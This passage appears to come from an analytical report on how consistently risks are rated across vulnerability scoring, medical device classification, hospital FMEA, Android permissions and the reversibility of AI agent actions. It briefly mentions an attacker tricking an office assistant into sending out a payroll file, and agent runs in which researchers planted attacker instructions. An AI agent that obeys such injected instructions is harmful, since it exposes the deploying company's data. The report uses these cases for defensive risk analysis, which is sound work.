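Some comparisons involve different scoring systems instead of different raters. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, applied four systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Besides CVSS, these were:

- the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days
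- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that recommends how urgently an organization should act
- the Exploitability Index, a machine-learning score based on a flaw's description and the product's history

Kappas between the systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03, and only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four.

The kappas near zero mostly mean that the systems measure different quantities, whereas between two people rating the same quantity they would mean that at least one was unreliable. A flaw might score 9.8 on CVSS and have a 2% chance of exploitation in the next month, and both figures could be right. Koscinski and colleagues' method also made low kappas almost inevitable. They divided each scale into bins, four for comparisons with SSVC and ten for the others, and counted a match only when a flaw fell into the same bin on both scales. EPSS gave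 just two flaws a probability above 0.7, while CVSS scores of 7 and above are common. Rank correlations, which don't depend on these bins, were still only weak to moderate between CVSS and the two exploitation scores.

Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues found a more orderly pattern in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (September 2026). They reconstructed the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015 and scored flaws in its equipment. Systems with similar purposes ranked the flaws similarly. The correlation was 0.77 between EPSS, extended to a full year, and IronMiner, a threat score from the defense company Lockheed Martin, which employs three of the study's authors. Both correlated only moderately with CVSS. SSVC correlated weakly with the others, but it gave 621 of 659 records its lowest priority, which left little room for a stronger correlation.

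Hellsten and colleagues conclude that disagreement between systems doesn't necessarily show that one of them is wrong. That is reasonable when the systems have different purposes, but versions 2 and 3 of CVSS both measure severity. Their exploitability and impact components ranked 113 flaws similarly, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.82, but their overall scores differed by 1.52 points on average and by as much as 5.7. A fixed threshold would therefore give different results for many flaws depending on the version, even though no rater had changed their judgment.

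Ratings of flaws can also be checked against something close to an external standard, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Koscinski and colleagues used this catalogue to test EPSS and found that fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws they checked had ever received a probability above 50% beforehand. They treat this as a failure of prediction, which is somewhat harsh, because a good 30-day forecast will rarely go above 50% if exploitation is rare. A fairer test would be whether attackers exploited about 5% of the flaws to which EPSS gave a 5% probability.

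### Severity used as if it were risk

A long-standing objection to CVSS is that companies treat its severity scores as a measure of risk. Spring and colleagues raised it in 2018 and also argued that neither evidence nor theory justified the formula. A later study by Mell and colleagues, with Spring as one of the lead authors, partly answers the second criticism. It shows that the formula closely represents the maintainers' judgment, but not that their judgment predicts harm.

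FIRST, the nonprofit that owns CVSS, agrees that severity isn't risk. It tells users in its documentation not to use CVSS as a measure of risk and to consider other factors, such as possible financial losses and threats to people's safety. Users can also adjust the base score with optional metrics for current threats and for their own systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* version 4.0 specification bases the score on the worst case for both the threats and the user's systems until someone enters better information.

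This reply is correct about what CVSS measures, but many companies don't use it that way. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, 56% of participants used CVSS in risk assessments and 59% used it to set priorities. Only 55% used the optional scores at work, although 70% wanted to adapt the base score. Adjusting a score takes local knowledge and time, but the typical assessment takes five minutes. Companies are therefore likely to treat an unadjusted version 4.0 score as a risk rating, even though it describes a worst case that may not apply to them.

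### A defect and a working tool

Publishing the answers behind a rating would also be useful for agent tools. Red Hat and SUSE can see exactly where they disagree about runC. Two reviewers who rate the office assistant's file tool "medium" and "high" can't see why they differ unless they also record what they assumed about the folder, its data and its backups. CVSS also shows that experience doesn't resolve an ambiguous question. Even veteran users disagree on whether visiting a web page is "user interaction", so toolmakers are unlikely to agree on whether a company's own backend is "open-world" without a more precise definition.

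Other parts of CVSS don't transfer to an agent's tools, because CVSS scores defects and these tools are working as designed. When the assistant emails a client at an employee's request, it doesn't harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, so all three impact metrics are "none" and the CVSS score is 0. To get any other score, a rater has to imagine a misuse, such as an attacker tricking the assistant into sending out the payroll file, and the score will depend on which misuse they imagine. The exploitability metrics also assume an attacker, but an agent can send a contract to the wrong person by mistake. Rating that kind of accident requires knowing how often the agent makes mistakes.

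In Wunder and colleagues' study, the item most like an agent tool was a website without the HttpOnly flag, a setting that makes cross-site scripting harder to exploit. Leaving the flag off does no harm by itself but can make another attack worse, much as an email tool does no harm until something else goes wrong. Severity ratings varied more for this item than for any of the other seven, and when 27 people rated it again, 15 put it in a different severity band. Some participants argued that it should score 0 because it wasn't a vulnerability. One falsely entered "physical" as the attack vector to get the low score they thought was right.

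Vulnerability scores and ratings of an agent's capabilities also inform different decisions. A vulnerability's score mainly determines how soon a company fixes it, so a score that is too high only wastes some effort, and that ends once the fix is in place. But a company that needs its agent's email tool will keep using it whatever the rating, so if the rating is too high, employees will face unnecessary approval requests for as long as the company uses the tool.

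## How consistently are medical devices put into risk classes?

Medical devices resemble an agent's tools more than software flaws do, because regulators rate products that work as designed. Raters also start with the manufacturer's account of the product's purpose, while reviewers of agent tools often have no such account. Yet when four regulatory experts independently classified the same health apps, they often disagreed about the class, and even about whether an app was a medical device. European authorities have a procedure for settling such disputes, so a product can get one official class even if experts working independently would not have agreed on it.

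### Classes based on a declared purpose

US and EU law defines the risk classes for medical devices and the duties for each. A device's class depends largely on its intended purpose, which in the EU means the use the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in the clinical evaluation.

The US sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, which carry the lowest risk, need no review before they go on sale. The manufacturer of a Class II device usually has to show that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. Class III devices generally need full approval, based on evidence about the device itself.

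The EU has four classes, and the manufacturer of a Class I device can usually declare on its own that the device meets the requirements. From Class IIa upward, a notified body, an independent organization with official authority to assess devices, has to check it. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts software as follows:

| Class | Software that belongs there |
|---|---|
| I | All software not covered below |
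| IIa | Provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors bodily processes |
| IIb | As IIa, but a decision could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, or changes in the vital signs it monitors could mean immediate danger |
| III | As IIa, but a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration in health |

Both systems draw on a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where regulators from different countries develop common guidance. The grid classifies software by the patient's state and the significance of the information the software provides. *Impact of the Regulatory Framework on Medical Device Software Manufacturers* (Beckers and Van Hoydonck, 2023) compares this grid with the EU's version. Each cell below gives the international category, from I to IV, and then the EU class.

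| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV / III | III / IIb | II / IIa |
| Serious | III / IIb | II / IIa | I / IIa |
| Non-serious | II / IIa | I / IIa | I / IIa |

Six of the nine cells are Class IIa in the EU version, so raters can sometimes choose different cells and still assign the same class. If two raters agree that a program drives treatment but disagree about whether the patient's condition is serious, they will choose different international categories (II and I) but the same EU class. The EU version gets this extra agreement by making fewer distinctions. For example, it puts a program that informs the treatment of a trivial complaint in the same class as one that drives the treatment of a serious illness.

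### One product under two sets of rules

Some software warns of dangerous drug interactions by comparing a new prescription with the medicines a patient already takes. In *Clinical Decision Support and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices*, Van Laere, Muylle and Cornu (2021) classified this kind of product under both systems and got very different results.

In the US, it may not be a device at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the US regulator, exempts software that meets four criteria:

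- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples of exempt software, as long as they meet the fourth criterion. The same program becomes a device, without any change to its code, if the company offers it to patients. It also becomes a device if doctors can't see why it gives a warning or would have to act too quickly to check.

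In the EU, the program is a device even if a doctor can check every warning. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017, under an earlier law, that software which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions is a medical device "in respect of that function", according to Soulier Avocats' *What type of software is to be considered as a medical device*. Van Laere and colleagues put it in at least Class IIa under Rule 11, but it could be IIb or III, depending on how the developer describes the intended use and how the notified body evaluates that description. A missed interaction may do no harm or may kill the patient, and the worst outcome determines the class.

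The US and EU results don't contradict each other, because the US exemption depends largely on whether a professional can check the software's reasoning, while the EU class depends on how much harm a decision could do. The range from IIa to III within the EU is more worrying, because two notified bodies could apply the same rule to the same program and choose different classes if one gave more weight to the possibility of a fatal interaction.

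### Four experts and 69 health apps

In *The regulatory status of health apps that employ gamification*, Freyer, Wrona and colleagues (2024) tested how closely experts agree when applying the EU rules. They selected the 69 health apps that used game elements, such as points or badges, from the most popular medical and fitness apps in the five most populous EU countries.

The four raters, all coauthors of the study, were well qualified. One was a professor of regulatory science, two had worked for the Irish and British device regulators, and the fourth was a digital health consultant. They received the apps in random order, had a written summary of the classes, and did not discuss their ratings. Each rater assigned every app its most likely class or marked it "not a device".

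Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 for whether an app was a device, 0.33 for its class and 0.37 for whether it complied with the law. The prevalence problem can't explain the first figure, because the panel's votes were split fairly evenly between "device" and "not a device". If about half of the votes were for "device", a kappa of 0.40 means that two experts agreed on about 70% of the apps on average, compared with 50% by chance.

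| Panel's verdict | Apps |
|---|---|
| Not a device | 32 |
| Class I | 10 |
| Class IIa | 7 |
| Class IIb | 1 |
| Either not a device or Class IIa | 8 |
| Anywhere from not a device to Class IIa | 4 |
| Anywhere from not a device to Class IIb | 4 |
| Anywhere from Class IIa to Class III | 3 |

For 16 apps, at least one expert judged that the app was not a medical device, while another judged that it was one and needed a notified body's approval, which is the main safeguard in the system.

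Some of the disagreement may have come from differences in what the experts knew. They could choose whether to try an app or rely on its description, and they downloaded only a minority of the apps. Some developers hadn't clearly stated an intended purpose, so the experts had to infer it from the app's claims and functions. Freyer and colleagues also blame ambiguous rules and kinds of software that lawmakers had not foreseen, and suspect that all these causes contributed.

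The panel mostly agreed with the official status of the seven apps that already had approval as medical devices, but this was not a blind test, because the experts had seen the public material about the approvals. They judged that all seven were devices and that six were in the right class. The seventh had been in Class I under the older EU rules, and they thought it would probably belong in Class IIa under the current ones.

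The other 62 apps had no approval. The panel considered 20 of them devices, 10 possible devices and 32 not devices. A developer without approval may still have followed the rules, having correctly judged that the app isn't a device. The experts also disagreed often, so the panel's verdict doesn't prove that a developer broke the law.

A single US expert assessed the 63 apps that were also available in the US. The expert considered 51 of them (81%) to be devices, while the EU panel considered 37 of 69 (54%) to be devices or possible devices. But only seven apps seemed to lack a required US approval, compared with 31 in the EU, because most of the US devices were in Class I and needed little or no prior review. Neither system was stricter for every product. Three apps for neurological rehabilitation were Class II in the US and Class I in the EU, while an app with an AI chatbot was Class II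 in the US and Class IIb or III in the EU.

### A new default for software

Like the experts, national authorities in the EU disagree about classification. Some have refused to register any app as a Class I device, while others have accepted such registrations. An analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Planned EU medtech changes and codified Helsinki procedure support consistent qualification* (2026), reports that an official evaluation of the EU rules also found divergent classifications, particularly for software and borderline products.

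In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making Class I the default for software under Rule 11. Software whose output informs or drives a patient's care would go into a higher class, depending on how serious the situation is. The proposal aims to spare makers of low-risk software the cost of a notified body's review.

Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, doubt that the new default would apply to much software. On their reading, software that informs care in a serious or critical situation would already be in Class IIa, and so would software for non-serious situations. If several parts of the rule apply, the strictest one determines the class.

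They also object that the reform moves the vague boundary between informing and driving care without making it clearer. Under the current EU grid, this boundary matters only for patients in a critical condition, where it separates Class IIa from IIb, and a notified body reviews the software either way. Under the proposal, it would help decide whether software can stay in Class I, which usually gets no outside review. Misjudging the boundary would then do more damage, and it could also affect which duties apply under the EU's AI Act.

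This objection is persuasive about consistency. Few products will benefit from the default if authorities read the new rule strictly, and if only some read it generously, the same program could need outside review in one country but not in another. But a clearer boundary would not necessarily be in a better place, and the Commission's aim of relieving low-risk software is separate from the question of whether raters will agree.

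The proposal is not yet law, so the current Rule 11 still applies. By August 26, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee had a draft report suggesting amendments. Freyer and colleagues thought the proposal could still be substantially revised, delayed or not adopted.

### How European authorities settle a dispute

The same proposal would write into law the Helsinki procedure, an existing way of settling disagreements named after the city where national authorities agreed on it in 2002. The current version is in *Helsinki Procedure 2021* (2021) by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of the EU member states.

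Suppose a manufacturer considers its drug-interaction program Class IIa, but a national authority thinks it may be Class III. The authority first checks the law, precedents and official guidance. If these don't settle the class, it can send the other authorities a standard form that describes the case, without naming the manufacturer or the product, and proposes a class with reasons. The other authorities have a month to reply.

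If more than 75% of the authorities that give an opinion agree, the first authority drafts an entry for a shared manual. After a round of comments, the authorities vote, and the entry passes if at least 75% of the votes are in favor. The process takes about five and a half months, plus the time until publication. Without a clear majority, the authorities gather more evidence and discuss the case at a meeting, and they may set up a task force or consult a scientific agency.

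The procedure produces one answer that later raters can look up, but it doesn't show that raters agree. Authorities that abstain or don't respond count as agreeing with the majority, so a published entry may reflect the considered opinion of only a few. The manual isn't legally binding, as NSF's *Revised MDCG classification and borderline guidance* (2026) notes, but it gives manufacturers and authorities a common reference. Its fifth version came out in April 2026.

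Nobody appears to have measured how much the procedure improves consistency, but classifications still diverged after it had been in use for more than 20 years. This may be partly because the procedure is slow and only a national authority can start it, although manufacturers and trade associations can ask one to do so.

The proposed law would let a manufacturer or notified body refer a dispute about a device's class directly to the national authority. The authority would have to consult other member states on a draft decision within 30 days. If none raised a substantiated objection, it would have to decide within 90 days of the referral. If one did, an expert panel would give an opinion within another 30 days, and the authority would then decide. An authority could also challenge the class of a device already on the market. Osborne Clarke expects the published decisions to gradually form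 something like case law. Freyer and colleagues think the procedure would only partly make up for the vague wording of Rule 11.

### Two hospital teams, two lists of dangers

Hospitals also rate risks in their own work, often with no outside body to settle differences between teams. A common method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which healthcare adopted from industries such as aerospace and car manufacturing. A team maps a process step by step and lists what could go wrong. It usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. The team then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

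Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, had two teams analyze the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams worked in parallel at two hospitals run by the same English health service trust. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarizes the results:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
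| Failures identified | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes identified | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of risk priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | – |

The second team's total was nearly four times the first team's, and the teams disagreed on which five failures were most serious. Much of the disagreement arose before scoring, because each team had listed about 33 failures that the other had not. Studies that give raters a fixed list can't detect this kind of disagreement. Two reviewers asked to work out what could go wrong with an AI agent's email tool might also list different failures.

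Some of the differences could be real, since two hospitals may not work in exactly the same way. But a researcher who later observed the process on the wards found the same main steps that both teams had mapped. Two teams are too few to show how large the differences usually are.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) then compared the teams' work with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of types that both teams had wrongly left out, and seven of those involved missed doses. The teams also expected failures to be more frequent and more harmful than the reports suggested. Incident reports are an imperfect standard because staff don't report everything, but they were enough to reveal a danger that both teams had overlooked.

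Members of one team can differ just as sharply. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a seven-person team that assessed lung radiotherapy at a British hospital. The members first scored 34 possible failures separately. For 17 of these, their scores for severity, probability or detection differed by more than five points on a 10-point scale. The team settled the differences at a two-hour meeting.

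The final list gives one score per item, so a reader can't tell which scores the members had disputed. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* contains even less information about disagreement. Two physicists scored the failures independently and then reached a consensus with their team, but nobody formally recorded how far apart the initial scores were.

A consensus meeting gives a hospital one list of failures to act on, much as the Helsinki procedure gives authorities one risk class. But the hospital's list doesn't bind or guide anyone else. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* found that two institutions using the same radiotherapy technique on the same equipment shared only six of their 20 highest-rated failures. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences in how the institutions operate. If so, both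 lists could be right. Medical device regulators have a stronger reason to insist on a single class, because the same device is sold in every country.

### A declared purpose for a general-purpose tool

A declared purpose gives every rater the same starting point and makes the manufacturer answerable for its claims. It works best for a narrow product, such as the drug-interaction program, whose purpose indicates who will use it and what could go wrong.

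But manufacturers write these descriptions, and Van Laere and colleagues expect them to aim for the lowest class they can get. A manufacturer's claims may also conflict with each other. One app in the 2024 panel study offered a chatbot called "AI doctor", while a disclaimer described the app as intended for general health information. The chatbot gave incorrect medical information when the researchers tested it, a danger that a rater relying on the disclaimer would have missed.

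Some general-purpose software is never put into a medical device risk class. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025) excludes software intended only for non-medical purposes, such as email and word processing, and adds that the risk of harm is not a criterion for whether software is a medical device. This makes sense for ordinary email. Otherwise, a hospital's email program would need approval just because someone could send the wrong dose with it.

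An agent can start doing the work of a medical device without any change to its declared purpose. Suppose a hospital uses the office assistant, and a nurse asks it to read a patient's medication list, check a new prescription for interactions and email the result to a doctor. A program made for this work would be at least Class IIa in the EU. But if the assistant's maker has declared only general office use, that purpose gives no reason to classify the assistant as a medical device.

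Judging software by function, as the Court of Justice does, helps when a program has fixed functions, such as one module for invoices and another for drug interactions. The assistant's maker can't list its functions this way, because the language model uses the file and email tools in new ways for each new request. Freyer and colleagues note that the proposed EU reform doesn't address broad or agentic AI systems of this kind.

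A company that deploys an agent could declare a narrower purpose itself, such as using the email tool only to arrange meetings with colleagues. The rating could rely on that purpose only if the tool's permissions enforced it by blocking outside addresses and attachments. Otherwise the tool could still send the payroll file to a stranger.

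## How much does the risk of one permission depend on where it is used?

The same permission can be nearly harmless in one setting and cause irreparable damage in another, so a rating that ignores the setting can be wrong even if every rater agrees on it. The longest record of this problem comes from phones. Google's Android operating system, which runs on more than three billion devices, gives each permission a fixed risk label, whichever app requests it. Studies of phone users show what such labels leave out, and recent experiments with agent tools show how much the setting affects whether anyone can undo a mistake.

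### One label for every app

An Android app needs permission to use the camera, read the contacts or get the user's location. Google's developer documentation defines two main levels of risk. A "normal" permission, such as internet access, poses minimal risk to other apps, the system or the user, and Android grants it automatically at installation. A "dangerous" permission, such as reading the contacts, gives an app private data or control over the phone that could harm the user, so the system may ask the user first. Google's 2012 definitions used almost the same wording.

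Fixed labels are consistent, because every phone with the same version of Android applies the same label to the same permission. But location access is labeled "dangerous" for both a map app and an alarm clock app, although only the map app obviously needs it, and Android has relied on users to notice the difference.

### Few people read the warnings

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could only accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online. They also interviewed 25 others and watched them install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 interviewees whose attention the researchers could assess, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew about them, and ten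 had never noticed them.

Three of the ten people who knew about the permissions said they used to look at them but had stopped. About 90% of apps came with a warning, so a warning did little to help users tell risky apps from safe ones. *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020) reports that only 13% of participants in a later study by Rajivan and colleagues clicked to view permissions.

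Felt and colleagues also tested whether people understood the warnings. Each survey participant answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only eight of 302 got all three right. An answer had to include every correct choice and no wrong ones, and 21% of answers met that standard, but 53% included at least one correct choice. Many people roughly understood a permission but misjudged its limits. For the permission to make phone calls, which Android listed under "Services that cost you money", 35% correctly chose placing calls and 32% wrongly chose charging purchases to a credit card.

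Even the researchers, who were specialists, could not tell from the camera permission's label what an app could do. They wrote the question believing that this permission didn't cover the photo library, and later discovered that any app could view or edit the library without any permission.

### How upset would you be?

In *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One*, Felt, Egelman and Wagner (2012) asked 3,115 smartphone users how upset they would be if an app did various things without permission. They ranked 99 risks, connected with 54 phone privileges, by how much each concerned users. In follow-up discussions with 41 users, people described the lowest-ranked risks as merely annoying, but said they might seek legal or financial retribution for the highest-ranked ones. The ranking measures severity as users see it. It doesn't include likelihood, which the researchers investigated separately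 by asking about people's experiences with misbehaving apps.

In *Risk Perceptions for Wearable Devices*, Lee, Egelman and colleagues (2015) repeated five of these scenarios that had ranked near the top or bottom with 1,782 internet users. Of these users, 6% said they would be "very upset" if an app made their phone vibrate without asking, compared with 56% if it took screenshots of other apps and 92% if it made calls or sent texts that cost extra.

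Lee and colleagues also examined how reactions depended on who received the data, using an imaginary computer worn on the head and combining 72 types of data with four recipients. On average, 42% of participants said they would be very upset if the data went only to the app's own server, compared with 69% for friends, 72% for the public and 75% for work contacts. The type of data mattered even more, with figures from 15% for the user's gender to 96% for a video of the user undressed. A label based on the type of data therefore covers the most important factor but misses the large effect of the recipient. Participants were reacting to invented situations, and people may behave differently when they want to use a real app.

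### The same request at another moment

To study real situations, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use for a week (*Android Permissions Remystified*, 2015). The phones recorded 27 million requests for permission-protected data or functions. They also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, such as those for location and text messages. Afterwards, participants looked at their screenshots, learned what the app had been doing, and said whether they would have blocked it. Most also answered questions about requests apps had made while the screen was off.

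| Situation | Requests judged | Would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| App visible | 243 | 29% |
| App running invisibly, screen on | 180 | 43% |
| Screen off | 250 | 50% |

The difference between visible and invisible apps was statistically significant. The difference between screen on and screen off was in the expected direction but was not significant.

People wanted to block 149 of the requests made while the screen was on, and they considered 79 of those irrelevant to the app's purpose. One participant wrote, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." Another was happy for a weather app to know their location.

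Wijesekera and colleagues then built statistical models to predict which requests a person would block. For requests made with the screen on, the best model used the person, the app and whether the app was visible. Adding the type of permission made the model slightly worse on a measure that penalizes needless complexity. Among the 12 permissions studied, knowing the app and whether it was visible was therefore more useful than knowing the type of permission. The type mattered more when the screen was off. Earlier researchers had already singled out all 12 permissions as sensitive, so the screen-on result doesn't show that the type of permission is unimportant in general.

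Answers also depended heavily on who was answering. A model that used only the person's identity fitted the data much better than one that used only the app making the request. Accounting for the setting can therefore explain some disagreements between raters, but people will still differ over the same request in the same setting.

The same permission can allow actions that expose sensitive data and actions that don't. An app with permission to read text messages can use it to fetch the messages or just to reset its connection to the message store. In the phone records, only 44% of requests that used sensitive permissions exposed sensitive data. But asking the user about each request was impractical, because these permissions came up 213 times an hour on an average phone.

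### Narrower access under the same labels

Later versions of Android kept the labels but changed when an app gets access and how much it gets. From Android 6.0, an app has to ask for a dangerous permission at the time it needs it, so the user has some idea of the reason. Android 10 added the option to share location only while the app is in use. 9to5Google reported that, according to Google, users chose this option more than half the time. Android 11 added an "Only this time" option for location, the microphone and the camera, and began to reset the permissions of unused apps, according to Google's documentation.

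Android 17 narrows access further by letting users choose which contacts to share and letting apps request just a phone number instead of the whole contact record, according to Android Authority. An app that receives one contact's phone number poses much less risk than one that copies the whole address book, though both are reading contacts. Google also requires apps designed for Android 17 to use a special button for one-time access to a precise location, and that access ends when the user closes the app.

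Other parts of the system still don't account for changes in an app's behavior. Android sorts permissions into groups, and once a user has allowed one permission in a group, an update to the app can add others from the same group without asking. For example, an app that reads text messages to find login codes can gain permission to send them. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) compared successive versions of 2.24 million apps and found additions of this kind in 17%. In the paper's tests on Android 16, the system granted the extra permission silently in all nine groups tried.

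The 17% is a share of apps in an archive, not of updates that users received. For 23% of the apps with such additions, the two versions came from different app stores. The number of apps adding permissions this way has also fallen, from about 22,000 in 2016 to between 500 and 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024. But Akanji and colleagues still recorded 23 silent additions in 96 days on one ordinary phone with 214 apps.

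Developers can also create permissions to control access to their app's data. If they don't choose a level, Android treats the permission as "normal", and any other app can get it automatically. Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app could reach the other's data this way, including contacts, login details and medical records. They tested 39 of the pairs on a phone and retrieved the data every time. By contrast, the Model Context Protocol defaults to the worst case for agent tools without annotations. This leads to unnecessary warnings, but it is safer than treating medical records as low-risk when a developer hasn't chosen a level.

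### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why a request can be acceptable in one situation and objectionable in another. According to the theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Applying the theory means asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. Patients expect a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to their employer. Likewise, the office assistant may send the payroll file to the company's accountant but not to a client, although both emails require the same permissions.

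The theory can help decide when to ask for approval. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposes a machine-learning model that detects when circumstances change. A user who lets a map app read their location while the app is on screen wouldn't have to approve that again, but the phone might ask if the app started reading their location in the background.

Applying the theory consistently is harder, because raters have to agree on the norms. Wijesekera and colleagues measured individuals' expectations and preferences, not shared norms. The large differences between their participants suggest that many uses of phone data have no settled norm. People's expectations can also rest on a misunderstanding. Participants could identify what an app was accessing only 44% of the time when the app was visible, and 29% of the time when it was invisible. A company can settle some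 of the norms for its own agents by writing down who may receive which data.

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy, so it doesn't cover everything an agent can do. If an agent deletes a customer's record by mistake, the company loses the record, even though nobody has received information they shouldn't have. How serious the mistake is depends largely on whether someone can restore the record.

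### Undoing an agent's work

In their study classing actions from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery directly. They tried three ways of undoing an edit on four small test files, each in four situations. They also ran six tools for Git and for SQLite, a widely used database program, through 16 scenarios. In some scenarios, another person changed something after the agent acted.

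| Agent's action | Way of undoing it | If nobody has changed anything since | If a colleague has made a later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Put back the saved copy | Restores the file | Erases the colleague's work |
| Edit a file | Merge the versions to remove only the agent's edit | Restores the file | Keeps work in another paragraph; stops if both edited the same line |
| Save a commit in Git | Go back one commit | Restores the project, unless a merge was in progress | Takes the colleague's commit out of the current history and leaves the agent's |
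| Create a database table | Delete the table | Restores the database, but can leave an empty internal table | Erases a row the colleague added |
| Change a database row | Write back the saved values if the row hasn't changed again | Restores the row | Keeps changes to other rows; stops if the colleague changed the same row |

The draft registry's R1 (restorable) label for Git commits was wrong during a merge, which combines two lines of work. The documented undo command restored the files but not the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. Someone who kept working could then save the combined files without any record that they came from a merge.

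Restoring a database to its previous state can itself be harmful. In one example, an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table then returned the database to exactly how it was before the agent acted, but also deleted the colleague's row. A check that only compared the database before and after would report success despite the loss.

A safer undo procedure first checks for later changes and stops if it finds any that it can't preserve. A person then has to decide what to do, so an action the agent could have reversed alone has in effect moved from R1 to R3, the class for recovery that needs someone's help. The rating may have been right when the agent acted and become wrong an hour later because a colleague made an edit.

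These tests can't show how often recovery fails in practice, because Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to test particular claims and used only a few small files and databases. Closing a browser tab was also reversible only in some situations. In the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, reopening the tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box, but in Safari it didn't. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers.

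The risk of a tool that seems only to read data may also depend on where it is used. A SELECT query can call functions that change data, so someone could use one to run a company's function for deleting expired orders. Waghmare and Sufi base their warning about SELECT on how databases work, but the three queries they tried left the data unchanged. A rater would still need to know which functions the company's database contains.

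### One tool in three systems

Suppose the office assistant gets a new tool called "delete record", which removes a customer's record when given an ID number. The company might connect it to a test copy of the database filled with invented customers, to the real database with a backup every night, or to a real database without backups. Suppose also that the assistant deletes the wrong record once in every 1,000 deletions, and that the costs of a mistake are as follows:

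| | Test copy | Real database, nightly backup | Real database, no backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can restore the record | The agent, by reloading the test data | An administrator | Nobody |
| Reversibility class | R1 | R3 | R4 |
| Cost of one wrong deletion | $1 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss per deletion | 0.1 cents | 5 cents | $5 |

The tool, its description and the agent's error rate are the same in each column, but the expected loss is 5,000 times higher in the last column than in the first. The Model Context Protocol's "destructive" label would apply to the tool in all three systems. Li and colleagues' five-level scale wouldn't distinguish the systems either, because raters using it have to ignore where a tool runs.

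The R3 rating for the database with backups is debatable, because knowing that backups exist isn't enough to determine the class. If the customer gave the company a new address in the morning and the assistant deletes the record in the afternoon, last night's backup won't contain the address. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme bases the rating on the worst effect, so a strict rater would choose R4. The rating could instead be R1 if the system saved each record just before deletion and the agent had the authority to restore it.

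Even the test copy may deserve a higher rating than R1. Developers sometimes fill a test database with real customers' data. If the copy is still connected to the company's email system, a deletion could send a customer a notice that their account has closed, and reloading the data wouldn't undo that.

### What a rater needs to know

A reviewer needs at least five kinds of facts to rate "delete record" properly. The tool's name, description and list of arguments provide only a small part of them.

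| Fact | Why it matters | What the description reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The record may be a duplicate or the only copy of a customer's history | The general kind of record |
| Authority | The agent's account may reach one team's customers or all of them, and may or may not be able to restore a record | Usually nothing |
| Backups | A copy may be missing, out of date or past its expiry date | Usually nothing |
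| Observers | A customer or another system may already have acted on the deletion | Usually nothing |
| Arguments | A call may delete one invented customer or an important client | Which arguments are possible, but not their values |

Reviewers who have only a permission's description must guess the conditions where it will be used. If half of them assume that someone can restore the record from a backup and half assume that nobody can, two random reviewers will agree only about half the time, even if they apply the rating scheme perfectly. Telling them that the database has backups would make their ratings more consistent, but the ratings would all be wrong if the backups had stopped working.

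Waghmare and Sufi give tools a cautious default class. A company that knows more about its own system can lower a tool's class if it records a reason, but not for an action that discloses information to outsiders.

A lower class also gives people fewer chances to notice a problem. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs in which agents added text to files 59 times. In 15 of these cases, saving a copy first would have lowered the class enough to avoid an approval request. Fourteen of the 15 were in runs where the researchers who made the recordings had planted an attacker's instructions. All 15 files could be restored in a simulation, so the lower class was correct about reversibility. But a company might still want a person to look at an edit when an attacker may be influencing the agent.

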